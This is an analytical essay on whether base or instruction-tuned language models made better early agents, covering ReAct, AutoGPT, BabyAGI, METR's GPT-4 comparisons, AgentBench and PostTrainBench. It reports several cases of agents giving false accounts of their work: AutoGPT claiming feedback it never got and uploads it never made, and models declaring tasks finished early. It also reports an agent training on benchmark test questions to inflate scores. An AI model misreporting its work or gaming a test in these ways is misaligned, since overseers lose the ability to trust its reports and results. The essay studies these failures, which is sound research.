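SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built for a robot in an office kitchen, avoided free writing altogether. The researchers had found that a prompted model sometimes proposed actions the robot could not perform, or wrote them in a form that was hard to parse. So they gave the robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description $\ell$ such as "find a sponge", and used the language model only to score them. For an instruction $i$ and a state of the world $s$, the program picks the skill with the highest value of

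$$p(\ell \mid i)\; p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell).$$

The first factor is the probability the language model assigns to the description as the next line of the plan. The second is a separately trained network's estimate of whether the robot could carry out the skill from where it is. The program adds the chosen skill to the prompt and repeats the procedure until "done", which is scored as another option, has the highest score. Like masking the model's tokens, choosing among scored options makes badly formed output impossible.

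Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM and with FLAN, Google's earlier instruction-tuned model. With PaLM, the system chose a correct plan for 84% of the instructions and the robot completed 74%. With FLAN, the figures were 70% and 61%. They tentatively attributed the difference to PaLM's broader training data. As with text-davinci-002, the two models differ in more than tuning, since PaLM is much larger. But PaLM, the better performer here, is the base model, so comparisons between models from different companies or generations do not consistently favour instruction tuning. SayCan also gave the tuned model little chance to show an advantage in following a format, because the program handled the format itself.

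Inner Monologue added feedback to the prompt after each action, reporting whether the action had succeeded and what objects were in view, so the model could retry or change its plan. Its tabletop experiments, in which a robot arm sorted and stacked blocks, used InstructGPT with worked examples and no further training. With feedback about progress, the system put blocks into bowls of the matching colour in 82% of simulated attempts, compared with 56% when it received only a list of objects.

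Yao and colleagues call Inner Monologue the first closed-loop system of this kind. It used an instruction-tuned model a few months before ReAct used PaLM. To compare the two approaches on one model, ReAct rewrote its ALFWorld examples so that the thoughts only restated the current goal and subgoal. PaLM's best result fell from 71% to 53%. This suggests that the content of the examples mattered a good deal, perhaps more than the difference between PaLM and text-davinci-002, which was 7.5 points.

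### Smaller models and fine-tuning

With the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct prompting scored worst of four methods on HotpotQA, behind plain answers, chain of thought and actions only. Yao and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from the examples in a prompt. Premise 2 looks right for models of this size.

The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller models on 3,000 trajectories that ReAct prompting had produced and that ended in a correct answer. The models learned to reproduce each whole trajectory from the question alone. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 64 trajectories each, or about 85 passes through the data. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on the other three methods' outputs, using 4,000 steps for actions only but just 1,000 or 2,000 for plain answers and chain of thought.

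Fine-tuning reversed the ranking, making ReAct the best of the four methods at both model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ReAct trajectories beat every way of prompting the 62-billion one, and the 62-billion model tuned the same way beat every way of prompting PaLM-540B. Models tuned to give plain or chain-of-thought answers did much worse, and soon deteriorated with more training. Yao and colleagues think this is because such tuning teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them false, while ReAct trajectories teach it how to look facts up, a skill that carries over to new questions.

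So a small amount of training made a large difference to an agent, which supports the general idea behind premise 3. But this training was tool-use fine-tuning on text that a prompted language model had written, starting from six human examples and a list of correct answers. Nobody had to rank outputs or write thousands of model replies, as contractors did for InstructGPT. The experiment doesn't show that the tuned models could do anything except answer HotpotQA-style questions, but it does show that a base model can be turned into a better agent without RLHF.

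### Dependence on matching examples

In 2024, researchers began to dispute how much of PaLM's success reflects an ability to act and how much reflects imitation of the prompt. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that ReAct works because the examples closely resemble the task. The final version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added more models and WebShop.

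They kept ReAct's program and changed only the examples. ALFWorld has six types of task, such as putting an object somewhere, heating one, or moving two. Yao and colleagues had always given the model two examples of the type it was about to face. Bhambri and colleagues replaced one or both with examples of another type from the same simulated house. The figures are the percentage of games won:

| Model | Two matching examples | One matching | None matching |
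|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 23.3 | 16.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26.7 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 60 | 6.6 |

With no matching example, every model nearly always failed. One matching example was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, but not for GPT-3.5 Instruct. The GPT-4 and Claude figures come from only 60 games each, so differences of ten points between them could be chance, but the drop in the last column is far too large for that.

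Part of that collapse may have occurred because the model didn't know how to word a command, even if it understood the task. ReAct's ALFWorld prompt doesn't list the valid commands, so the model has to learn their wording from the examples. For games about putting an object somewhere, Verma and colleagues substituted examples about examining an object under a lamp. Those examples show commands for going, taking and using, but not for putting.

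Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They prompted GPT-3.5 Instruct with examples of moving one object and asked it to move two, which takes the same commands twice. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

Verma and colleagues' test with synonyms is less convincing. Replacing the names of objects in the examples, such as "cabinet" with "cupboard", cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate to 1.6%. But their printed example prompt shows that an automatic replacement also changed parts of other words, turning the command to open the refrigerator into "oballpointpen refrigerator 1". A model that copies this will fail for reasons unrelated to synonyms.

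They also tested whether thoughts matter by replacing every thought in the examples with a stock phrase about taking a deep breath. GPT-3.5 Turbo and both versions of GPT-4 did no worse, but GPT-3.5 Instruct lost about ten points and Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%. The June 2023 GPT-4 won 70% of its games with no thoughts and 26.7% with ReAct. PaLM had done better with ReAct than without thoughts. Google has since retired PaLM, so nobody can repeat the original experiment.

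Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve and adapt what is in the prompt instead of reasoning. The OpenAI and Claude models they tested were all instruction-tuned, yet ReAct still depended on matching examples. With ReAct's own prompts, none of the five models in the table reached PaLM's 71%, and only Claude 3 Opus came close to PaLM's average of 57%.

Instruction tuning seems to have hurt performance in some cases. Claude models won no games until the researchers told them to output only an action. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, also won none, because it kept adding justifications that the program could not read. Those models write like assistants talking to a person, while ReAct's prompt calls for the next line of a game transcript. The instruction that helped the larger Claude models reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate to about 1%. A more forgiving parser would probably have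 let some of the failed runs succeed, so the zeros reflect a mismatch between model and scaffold rather than a lack of ability.

On WebShop, all the models bought the right product less than 10% of the time, compared with 40% for PaLM. Bhambri and colleagues did not have the original requests, so they drew new ones at random. They think this may have removed a resemblance between the examples and the requests. An unnoticed difference in the set-up could also explain a gap that large.

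Nobody ran these variations on PaLM. A base model would probably handle examples of the wrong type no better than tuned models, because the examples are its only indication of what to do beyond the task's one-line description. Yao and colleagues' result therefore probably shows that a base model in 2022 could run a scaffold for the type of task demonstrated in its examples.

ReAct needed only a few examples to demonstrate a task. Yao and colleagues used 28 example trajectories across all four benchmarks: 18 for ALFWorld, six for HotpotQA, three for Fever and one for WebShop. They used the same six HotpotQA examples for questions about films, mathematicians and mountains. A company with a fixed set of tasks, such as handling refunds, could have written its examples in a few days.

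A program for arbitrary goals cannot prepare in this way. As a compromise, Bhambri and colleagues tried a prompt with one example of each of the six ALFWorld task types. For models with enough room in their context, it worked about as well as two matching examples. But the program still had to know the task type in advance, because it put the matching example last, where it had helped GPT-3.5 Turbo most.

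## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: agents run by written instructions

AutoGPT and BabyAGI accept any goal a user types, so their builders could not prepare matching examples as Yao and colleagues had for ReAct, and wrote instructions instead. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traces AutoGPT to Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, who uploaded it to GitHub on 30 March 2023. Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle, created BabyAGI after he noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and thought a program might run the whole company. Within weeks, users were tweeting videos of BabyAGI looking for sales leads, and others were using AutoGPT to research products or prepare podcasts.

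### The parts of AutoGPT's prompt

The forum post *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* reproduces the whole prompt, which a developer had spent a night running through GPT-4 by hand. AutoGPT had no command for booking a flight, but a user could have asked it to find one. The prompt would then have looked roughly like this:

| Part | Content | Demand on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The agent's name, a one-line job description and an order to decide without the user's help | Take up a task from its description |
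| Goals | 1. Find the cheapest flight to Oslo on 12 May. 2. Save the details to a file. | Take up the task and hold the goal |
| Constraints | Short-term memory is limited to 4,000 words, so save important information to files; use only the listed commands | Hold the goal |
| Commands | Twenty numbered lines, each with a name and its arguments, including `google`, `write_to_file` and `task_complete` | Write readable output; declare the task finished |
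| Resources | Internet access, long-term memory, files, and helper agents that run on GPT-3.5 | None directly |
| Performance evaluation | Review and criticise your own decisions; use as few steps as possible | Change course after an error |
| Response format | A JSON template with room for one command | Write readable output; stop after an action |

None of these parts shows an agent at work. The template comes closest, but it holds placeholders such as "reasoning" and "command name" where a real reply would have content. It has five fields for thoughts, one of them for self-criticism, and then the command. For the Oslo search, the last line of a good reply would be:

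```
"command": {"name": "google", "args": {"input": "flights to Oslo 12 May"}}
```

A copy dated 19 April, *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), has the same structure but lists nineteen commands, including one that runs shell commands on the user's computer. LangChain published its own version of the code that assembles the prompt. It joins the constraints, commands, resources, evaluation rules and response format, and has no slot for worked examples.

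GPT-4 followed the format well. Given the goal of writing a short story about flowers, it filled in every field and chose to search for the meanings of different flowers. Its plan had seven steps, including two at the end that the user hadn't asked for: generating a cover image and tweeting the story to the user.

AutoGPT adds the model's earlier replies and the results to the prompt, so only the first reply depends entirely on the written instructions. From the second step on, the model can imitate its earlier replies, which helps if the first one was good. The developer observed that this history, if kept in order, reinforces the pattern of thinking and then acting.

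AutoGPT's builders designed it for an instruction-tuned model. The project's description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, presents the program as a showcase for GPT-4. The set-up notes in *Auto GPT* describe a "smart" model, GPT-4, and a "fast" one, which could be gpt-3.5-turbo or GPT-4.

### BabyAGI's loop

BabyAGI is much simpler, with 105 lines of code. Nakajima (2023), in *babyagi*, describes a loop that runs until the user stops it:

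1. The program takes the first task from a list.
2. It sends the objective and the task to the model, which writes a result.
3. It stores the result in Pinecone, a database that can later find texts with a similar meaning.
4. It sends the model the objective, the latest result and the current list, and asks for new tasks.
5. It asks the model to put the list in order of priority, then returns to step 1.

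Each of the three requests to the model has its own prompt. In Outlines' *babyagi.py*, a simplified translation of the program, the prompt for step 2 tells the model it is an AI performing one task towards an objective, states the task and ends with "Response:". The prompt for step 4, reproduced in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, likewise begins by telling the model it is a "task creation AI". Neither prompt opens with an example of a task and its result.

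BabyAGI requires less of a model than AutoGPT does. The model never has to declare the work finished, and it writes plain text and lists instead of JSON commands. The program can be this simple because, as Kahn notes, Nakajima's original version did not act on the model's responses, so the model "executed" a task only by writing about it.

A user on the same forum as AutoGPT's critic gave his own variant of BabyAGI the objective of becoming a machine learning expert, with "Learn about tensors" as the first task. The loop worked as designed, but no learning took place. GPT-4 output a claim that it had already learned about tensors, followed by a short introduction to them. It then added seven more topics to the list and wrote an essay on the first, the differences between two software libraries.

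Kahn describes BabyAGI as software built on GPT-4, but by early April its default model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which is also instruction-tuned. Nakajima's instructions also allow any other OpenAI model (these then included the base model davinci) or LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta that users could run on their own computers. He gives no results for either alternative.

### The difficulty of using examples instead

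Models running ReAct nearly always failed when the examples showed a different type of task from the one they had to do. AutoGPT's users might want a website one day and market research the next.

Length was another obstacle. According to a forum post from the period, *BabyAGI Impressions*, the older ChatGPT model could handle about 4,000 tokens at once and GPT-4 about 8,000 by default. AutoGPT's instructions take up roughly 900 tokens, and each of GPT-4's replies in the flower story about 250. Suppose that the result of each command takes another 250. A single worked example with ten steps then needs

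$$10 \times (250 + 250) = 5{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

This exceeds the smaller limit and leaves about 2,100 tokens under the larger one, enough for four steps of the real task. These are estimates, and a builder could have shortened the replies considerably, since ReAct's thoughts were often a single sentence.

Teaching only the format would have taken much less space, since one sample reply of 250 tokens shows where the brackets and the command go. AutoGPT could have included one, and it would probably have helped a base model. But a sample reply about flowers does not show how to break an unfamiliar goal into steps, which AutoGPT left to the model.

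### AutoGPT on models with less training

We can only infer how a large base model of early 2023 would have responded to AutoGPT's prompt. The prompt resembles software documentation, and its last line specifies output that a Python function can read. A base model might continue with more documentation, or with Python code to parse that output. It might also write a valid reply, because documentation often gives a sample after describing a format. Ending the prompt with "Response:" and an opening bracket would make a valid reply more likely, and masking invalid tokens could guarantee valid JSON. It is harder to predict whether the command in that JSON would serve the user's goal.

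BabyAGI's prompts probably suit a base model better than AutoGPT's do. "Response:" marks where an answer belongs, and the numbered lists a model would have to continue are common on web pages. A base model could plausibly have kept the loop running, but with results even further from the objective.

Testing newer base models cannot show what 2023 base models would have done with AutoGPT's prompt. The newer models' training text may well include that prompt followed by good replies, since people posted both on the web, as in the forum post about the flower story.

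The developer rhohndorf (2023) came closest to a test in *Auto-Llama-cpp*, a version of AutoGPT that runs on a user's own computer. He tried LLaMA with 13 billion parameters and Vicuna, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna did "much better" at answering in the required JSON and at making sense. The comparison is unusually clean in one respect, because the two models differ mainly in that fine-tuning.

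In other respects it is weak evidence. It is one person's impression, without numbers, of small models he had compressed to fit on his machine. He used a prompt written for GPT-4, which puts a base model at a disadvantage. Even with these models, he spent most of his time dealing with invalid JSON and a context window that was too small, though "sometimes it works". Vicuna also started every answer with a label from its training conversation format, and he could not get it to stop. Constrained decoding would have fixed the JSON syntax and removed the label, but it would not have made LLaMA's answers more sensible.

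Other developers who moved these agents to local models mostly chose tuned ones. *gpt-llama.cpp* (2023), a program that substitutes local models for OpenAI's, used Vicuna in its demonstration and offered "basic" support for AutoGPT by late April. The installation script in aorumbayev's *autogpt4all* sets up AutoGPT with a local model, by default a tuned 13-billion-parameter model called snoozy. These choices show what was convenient, since a developer with a tuned model at hand has little reason to test how far a base model could get.

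### Failures in 2023

Instruction tuning let the loop run, but the results were poor. Avram Piltch used both programs for a couple of weeks and reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI's New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* that he could not find "a single practical use case" in which they did a good job.

In his most successful session, he asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an invented web design company and told it to stop when it was done. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, AutoGPT had produced three HTML files. The privacy policy listed the kinds of personal information the company would collect, although he had specified that it collected no user data. The home page described a team of experienced developers that did not exist.

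AutoGPT also reported actions it had not taken. While writing a Windows tutorial, it planned to test the draft on a group of users. About ten seconds later it reported that it had refined the text in response to their feedback, but the text had barely changed. During the website task it praised itself for uploading the files to a server, although Piltch had given it no login and knew of no command it could use to upload them. Instructed to criticise itself, it filled the "criticism" field with quality standards that its work then failed to meet.

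BabyAGI had trouble keeping to its goal. When Piltch asked for five Windows tutorials, it listed five, wrote the first, then replaced the list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had already covered. It would have continued until his OpenAI credit ran out. Given its default objective of solving world hunger, it planned to collaborate with governments and set up food banks. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* likewise found that the general-purpose agents of the time could do little beyond making lists.

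These failures mostly involve the later demands in the table above. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could usually start a task from its description and write a command in the right format. They were much worse at noticing that something had not happened, keeping to a plan and stopping. Since each reply became part of the next prompt, a false claim of success early in the run could cause errors in every later step.

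Some failures came from the instructions. Piltch thought the agents' biggest problem was that they never asked the user for details, but AutoGPT's prompt forbade the model to seek the user's help, so GPT-4 may have been following that instruction. By default, AutoGPT did wait for approval before each step, and one of Piltch's readers pointed out that a user could type comments then. In his own version, the developer in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* added a command for asking the user a question. He also removed the helper agents, which roughly halved the number of calls to the model.

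He then tested the new prompt on booking a flight. The model asked for the route, the dates and the number of passengers, offered a choice of flights and booked the one the customer picked. Its replies were all in valid JSON, though the prompt contained no worked example. However, it booked the wrong dates. The prompt gave the date as Thursday 20 April 2023, and the customer wanted to leave the next Monday and return on the Friday, but the model booked Tuesday 25 and Saturday 29 April. The program did not detect the error, and the developer, who called the result "rock solid", did not notice it.

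In its notes for version 0.3.0, Significant Gravitas attributed most of AutoGPT's remaining issues to how the program generated prompts and to its memory. Later in 2023 it ran a contest for general-purpose agents with a public leaderboard. It announced in *AutoGPT* that a different program, evo.ninja, took the top place. The announcement gives no scores, so it shows only that other designs had overtaken the original.

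Development also slowed. Significant Gravitas' *Tags*, a dated list of versions, shows seven releases of AutoGPT between 19 June and 11 August 2023 and then none until 14 December. Release dates are poor evidence of how many people used the program, particularly as its developers were also redesigning it, though interest may have fallen then too.

### Later designs

By July 2023, AutoGPT had begun to support OpenAI's function calling, which uses models trained to write tool calls, according to Significant Gravitas' *Releases*. By late 2024 it had become a platform where users assemble agents from ready-made blocks, according to Significant Gravitas' *AutoGPT agpt-platform-beta-v0.2.0*. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*, an online guide to agent software, lists Nakajima's script as archived and credits it with teaching thousands of developers how to build an agent, but not with solving real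 problems well.

The practice of giving agents written goals outlived both programs. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 recent models 77 long tasks, such as repairing a scientific analysis or reproducing a published experiment. The agent works in a terminal for up to three hours, with a written instruction as its only specification. Across all models, the median successful run took 57 minutes, slightly longer than AutoGPT had taken to produce three bad web pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 37 of the 77 tasks, meaning it earned at least 95% of the available score on each, and completed 33 of those in full.

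Some of the old weaknesses remain. In the first 40 steps of longer runs, 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for the runner-up, GPT-5.6 Sol. The fastest models often reported that a task was finished long before it was. The scaffold checked each of these reports and resumed the run if the report was false, which could limit the damage.

A good enough model can therefore act as a useful agent by following written instructions, without step-by-step examples of completed tasks. But developers have since trained models extensively on tool use, so the improvement since 2023 cannot be credited to the narrower kind of instruction tuning used for InstructGPT.

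For the argument about alignment research, AutoGPT is better evidence than ReAct that early agents depended on instruction tuning in practice. Tuning may not have been strictly necessary, since a determined builder might have got a base model to run the loop with sample replies, masking and retries. But the one direct comparison favours the tuned model, and even that model barely managed the loop.

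Instruction tuning made AutoGPT possible in the spring of 2023, and this public demonstration drew developers and investors to the idea of agents. But AutoGPT's results were poor, and useful general-purpose agents needed further improvements in the models. To argue that instruction tuning hastened those agents, one has to show that alignment research or the early excitement brought those improvements forward too.

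## Base and instruction-tuned models compared as agents

In March 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran base and tuned versions of GPT-4 as agents. With a simple scaffold, the base version succeeded at 5% of a varied set of tasks and a tuned version at 30%. This is the best evidence for premise 2, that base models of the time could not act on written instructions well enough. But METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, and other studies suggest that a different prompt or scaffold can change a model's score by more than 25 points.

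### GPT-4 before and after tuning

METR wanted to estimate how much more capable a model could become if its developer, or someone who had stolen it, kept improving it after a safety test. It used four OpenAI models:

- gpt-4-base, the pre-trained model without further training
- gpt-4-0314, the version OpenAI released in March 2023
- gpt-4-0613, the update of June 2023
- gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from the same month

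METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably came from a different base model, so the difference could not be due to later training alone.

The agents attempted 195 tasks from 12 families. METR ran each task in small families three times, which gives these families more weight in the total.

| Kind of task | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering and reasoning | Rough numerical estimates without the internet; difficult science questions with it | 61% |
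| Coding and computer systems | Repairing a faulty server; building a small web service | 36% |
| Cybersecurity | Two very easy hacking challenges | 2% |
| AI research | Training an image model to recognise dishes | 1% |

Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. The agents' scores had stopped rising by that limit, so a longer run would probably not have raised them.

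METR built four scaffolds, which roughly follow the development of its own agents over the previous year:

- **Basic:** a short prompt explains the situation and the format for actions. The only tools are Bash, for commands to the operating system, and Python.
- **Chat:** the prompt uses OpenAI's chat format, and the model calls tools through OpenAI's function calling.
- **All tools:** the agent can also browse the web, edit files and look at images.
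- **All tools with a reward model:** the model proposes eight actions at each step, and a second model, which METR trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picks one.

The GPT-4 base model and both tuned releases ran in the basic scaffold. METR added a worked example of agent behaviour to the base model's prompt.

| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-base | Basic, with a demonstration | 5% ± 2 |
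| gpt-4-0613 | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| gpt-4-0613 | All tools with a reward model | 38% ± 6 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI's tuning added about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's improvements to the scaffold added eight points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model for instruction-following and "basic agency" before testing it for dangerous abilities. It also suggested, more tentatively, that large further gains are hard to get after competent tuning.

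This comparison is better controlled than any between PaLM and OpenAI's models, because both versions of GPT-4 had the same pre-training. But the chat scaffold used gpt-4-0613 through function calling. OpenAI had by then trained the model to write tool calls as well as to follow instructions, so the 25-point gap reflects the combined effect of instruction tuning and tool-use fine-tuning.

METR gives two reasons why it may have overestimated the gap. It included some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded at least once, which favours tasks that tuned models can do. It also thinks a better prompt would probably have raised the base model's score.

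The base model's 5% score may overstate its ability as an agent. GPQA, the set of science questions, carries 20% of the suite's weight. Its questions usually offer four possible answers, so a model that guessed on all of them would score about 5% on the whole suite even if it failed everything else. Unless METR changed that format, the base model could have earned its score with very little success on tasks that require tools.

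Because failures compound over a run, the difference at each step may be smaller than the overall gap. Over ten independent steps, a model that got each one right 74% of the time would complete 5% of the tasks, and one that got each right 89% of the time would complete about 30%. If a parser could detect all of the weaker model's errors, one retry per step would raise its success rate to

$$(1-0.26^2)^{10} \approx 0.50.$$

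Bad decisions in valid syntax would not trigger the same retries. The overall scores don't show which kind of error gpt-4-base made.

METR's result is also consistent with PaLM's success in ReAct, where PaLM saw examples of the type of task it was about to do. A general demonstration of an agent at work cannot match 12 task families that range from server repairs to science questions. The 5% figure is therefore more relevant to AutoGPT, which had to accept any goal, than to a scaffold built for a known type of task.

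### GPT-3 and the reasoning models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports METR's tests of models going back to GPT-2. METR timed skilled people on the tasks and then had agents attempt them. For GPT-3, it used the base model davinci-002.

| Model | Tasks of 1–30 seconds (66) | Tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours (97) | Tasks of 8 hours (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
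| davinci-002 (base) | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (tuned) | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (tuned) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (tuned) | 98% | 30% | 0% |
| o1-preview (tuned to reason) | 100% | 44% | 2% |
| o1 (tuned to reason) | 100% | 54% | 7% |

The shortest tasks are single questions, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and require no scaffold loop. A prompt with worked examples was enough for davinci-002 to answer most of them correctly, though it could have got a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

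davinci-002 never succeeded at a longer task. This does not prove that agents need tuning, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, succeeded at only 1% of the tasks in the middle column. Tuning davinci-002 might have raised its score only from 0% to 1%. The large jump came between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and GPT-4, which were both tuned. GPT-4 had more and better pre-training, and weaker pre-training could also account for much of davinci-002's failure.

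One published excerpt shows how davinci-002 failed. The scaffold had reminded it to put each command between tags with the tool's name in angle brackets. The model instead wrote five lines in the style of a terminal log, each with a tool's name, a single ">" and a command. It created an empty file, loaded a Python module, waited ten seconds, exited and submitted an answer, without stopping for a result.

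Constrained decoding would have corrected the syntax, and a stop sequence would have ended the reply after the first command. The commands still would not have been useful, because the task was to write a Python script and the model wrote none. This is only one excerpt, but in it the model both got the format wrong and did not attempt the task.

OpenAI had trained o1-preview and o1 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They scored far higher than GPT-4o, but not in the same scaffold. Kwa and colleagues had found that the two models seemed to have trouble using tools and responding to feedback, and built different scaffolds for them. The one for o1 works as follows:

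1. The model writes a plan.
2. It proposes three actions based on the plan and three that ignore it.
3. It rates each of the six actions twice, on a scale from −2 to 2.
4. The program executes the action with the highest average.

Post-training for reasoning therefore did not guarantee a good agent, but it did coincide with better recovery from errors. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that 12 failed because the model kept repeating an action that did not work. Only two of 32 failed runs by o1 failed for that reason. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets of failures are not strictly comparable, because o1 solved the easier tasks and so failed mostly at harder ones.

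Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time getting o1 to perform well, but they ran davinci-002 in the same basic scaffold as GPT-4, with at most minor changes. If they had tested o1 that way, it might have looked like a much worse agent than it was.

### AgentBench compares different kinds of tuning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux terminal, a database, ALFWorld's simulated house and an online shop. They recorded how each run ended:

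| Outcome | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Normal end, successful or not | 61.5% | 39.1% |
| Invalid format | 6.0% | 10.4% |
| Action not allowed | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Too many turns or endless repetition | 24.9% | 36.9% |
| Text too long for the model | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues attribute most invalid formats and actions to poor instruction-following. Their table covers eight commercial models and 19 open ones, including the chat versions of Llama 2, the instruct versions of Code Llama, and fine-tuned models such as Vicuna and Koala. All of them had instruction tuning except possibly CodeGeeX2, a small model for code, so the table does not compare tuned with untuned models. The open models also had at most 70 billion parameters. The results therefore mainly show that better tuning, larger size or both reduced errors.

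Comparing Vicuna-13b with the chat version of Llama-2-13b comes closer to isolating the effects of tuning. The two share a base model, but only Vicuna was tuned on ChatGPT conversations. Vicuna scored 0.93 overall and Llama scored 0.77, which Liu and colleagues took as evidence that high-quality tuning data makes better agents.

Vicuna's lead over Llama depends on one puzzle game. The overall score divides a model's result in each environment by the average result of all 27 models, then averages across environments. Most models did very badly at the puzzle game, so Vicuna's 8% there raised its overall score a lot, while Llama scored zero. Without that game, Llama would have led by 0.88 to 0.74. In a card game, Llama scored 26.4 and Vicuna 0.1. The two sets of tuning data produced agents with different strengths, and neither was clearly better overall.

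Text-davinci-002 was trained with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so their scores allow a rough comparison of the two methods. Text-davinci-003 did better in five of the eight environments and scored 1.71 overall, against 1.25 for text-davinci-002. But text-davinci-002 still scored higher than every open model, which suggests that RLHF was not essential for a competitive agent in 2023.

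Tuning also caused some errors. In the database environment, the prompt required each reply to contain a line labelled "Action" and a query, but GPT-4 sometimes wrote a short lesson on how to update a table instead. Liu and colleagues suspect that models fall back on output patterns learned in training. They graded database replies strictly and allowed no retries, and 53% of all runs in that environment ended with an invalid format.

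### Function calling in 2026

The models in these studies are now of historical interest. A more recent comparison covers small open models whose developers published both a base and a tuned version. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, used two sizes of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They wanted to find out whether AI agents could do the post-training, meaning all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. To have something to compare the agents with, they measured the base models and the official tuned versions on seven benchmarks. The figures are averages over the four models, in per cent:

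| Benchmark | Base, standard test | Base, few-shot | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 71.5 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 36.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 29.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 70.2 |
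| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 51.1 |

The standard test is zero-shot (it gives no worked examples) on every benchmark except GSM8K, and it puts each question into a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. Base models have not been trained to answer in this layout, and on GPQA they did worse than random guessing. The few-shot test drops the template and adds worked examples.

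On GSM8K, the base models' score more than doubled in the few-shot test, even though the standard test already included ten worked examples. Removing the chat template probably accounts for much of that gain.

Function calling is the benchmark closest to an agent's work. The model receives a request and a function description, and must write a correct call with the exact arguments. Examples in the prompt made almost no difference here. The two Qwen models and SmolLM3 scored zero, and Gemma scored 6.7%.

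This result is the strongest evidence for premise 3, that only tuning could supply what base models lacked, but it probably understates what the base models could do. With few-shot prompting, the larger Qwen base model wrote correct programs for 68% of the HumanEval problems. A model that can do this should sometimes write a correct function call, so its score of exactly zero suggests that it was writing calls in a format the test did not accept. Rank and colleagues also say that base models often fail because of the format of their answers, not because they lack knowledge. Constrained decoding could test whether format explains the zero score.

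The experiment also shows that brief tuning can make a base model good at function calling. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a base model on one benchmark. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. Agent-run training raised SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84% for its official version. The agents trained each model for a single test, whereas the official versions have to be good at many things.

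The 89% figure warrants some caution because, across 12 runs on this benchmark, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used test questions as training data for three of the four base models. Rank and colleagues had another AI model check for cheating and gave flagged runs the untrained model's score, but they acknowledge the check may miss cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are better evidence because the check found no violations in its runs. The model raised the average function-calling score from 1.5% to 62.8%, though scores varied widely between runs.

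All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. A few added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and only one attempt used preferences between responses. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' success in fine-tuning small PaLM models on ReAct trajectories. A base model needs some help to call functions reliably, but a few hours of imitation on a narrow set of examples can be enough, without RLHF or broad instruction tuning. However, a function call is only one step of an agent's work, and none of these results shows that the trained models could complete a long task.

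### The elicitation problem

A model's test score depends on both its ability and the quality of elicitation, the effort to get the model to show what it can do. The quality of elicitation is particularly uncertain for base models, because scaffold builders usually develop their prompts by watching instruction-tuned models make mistakes.

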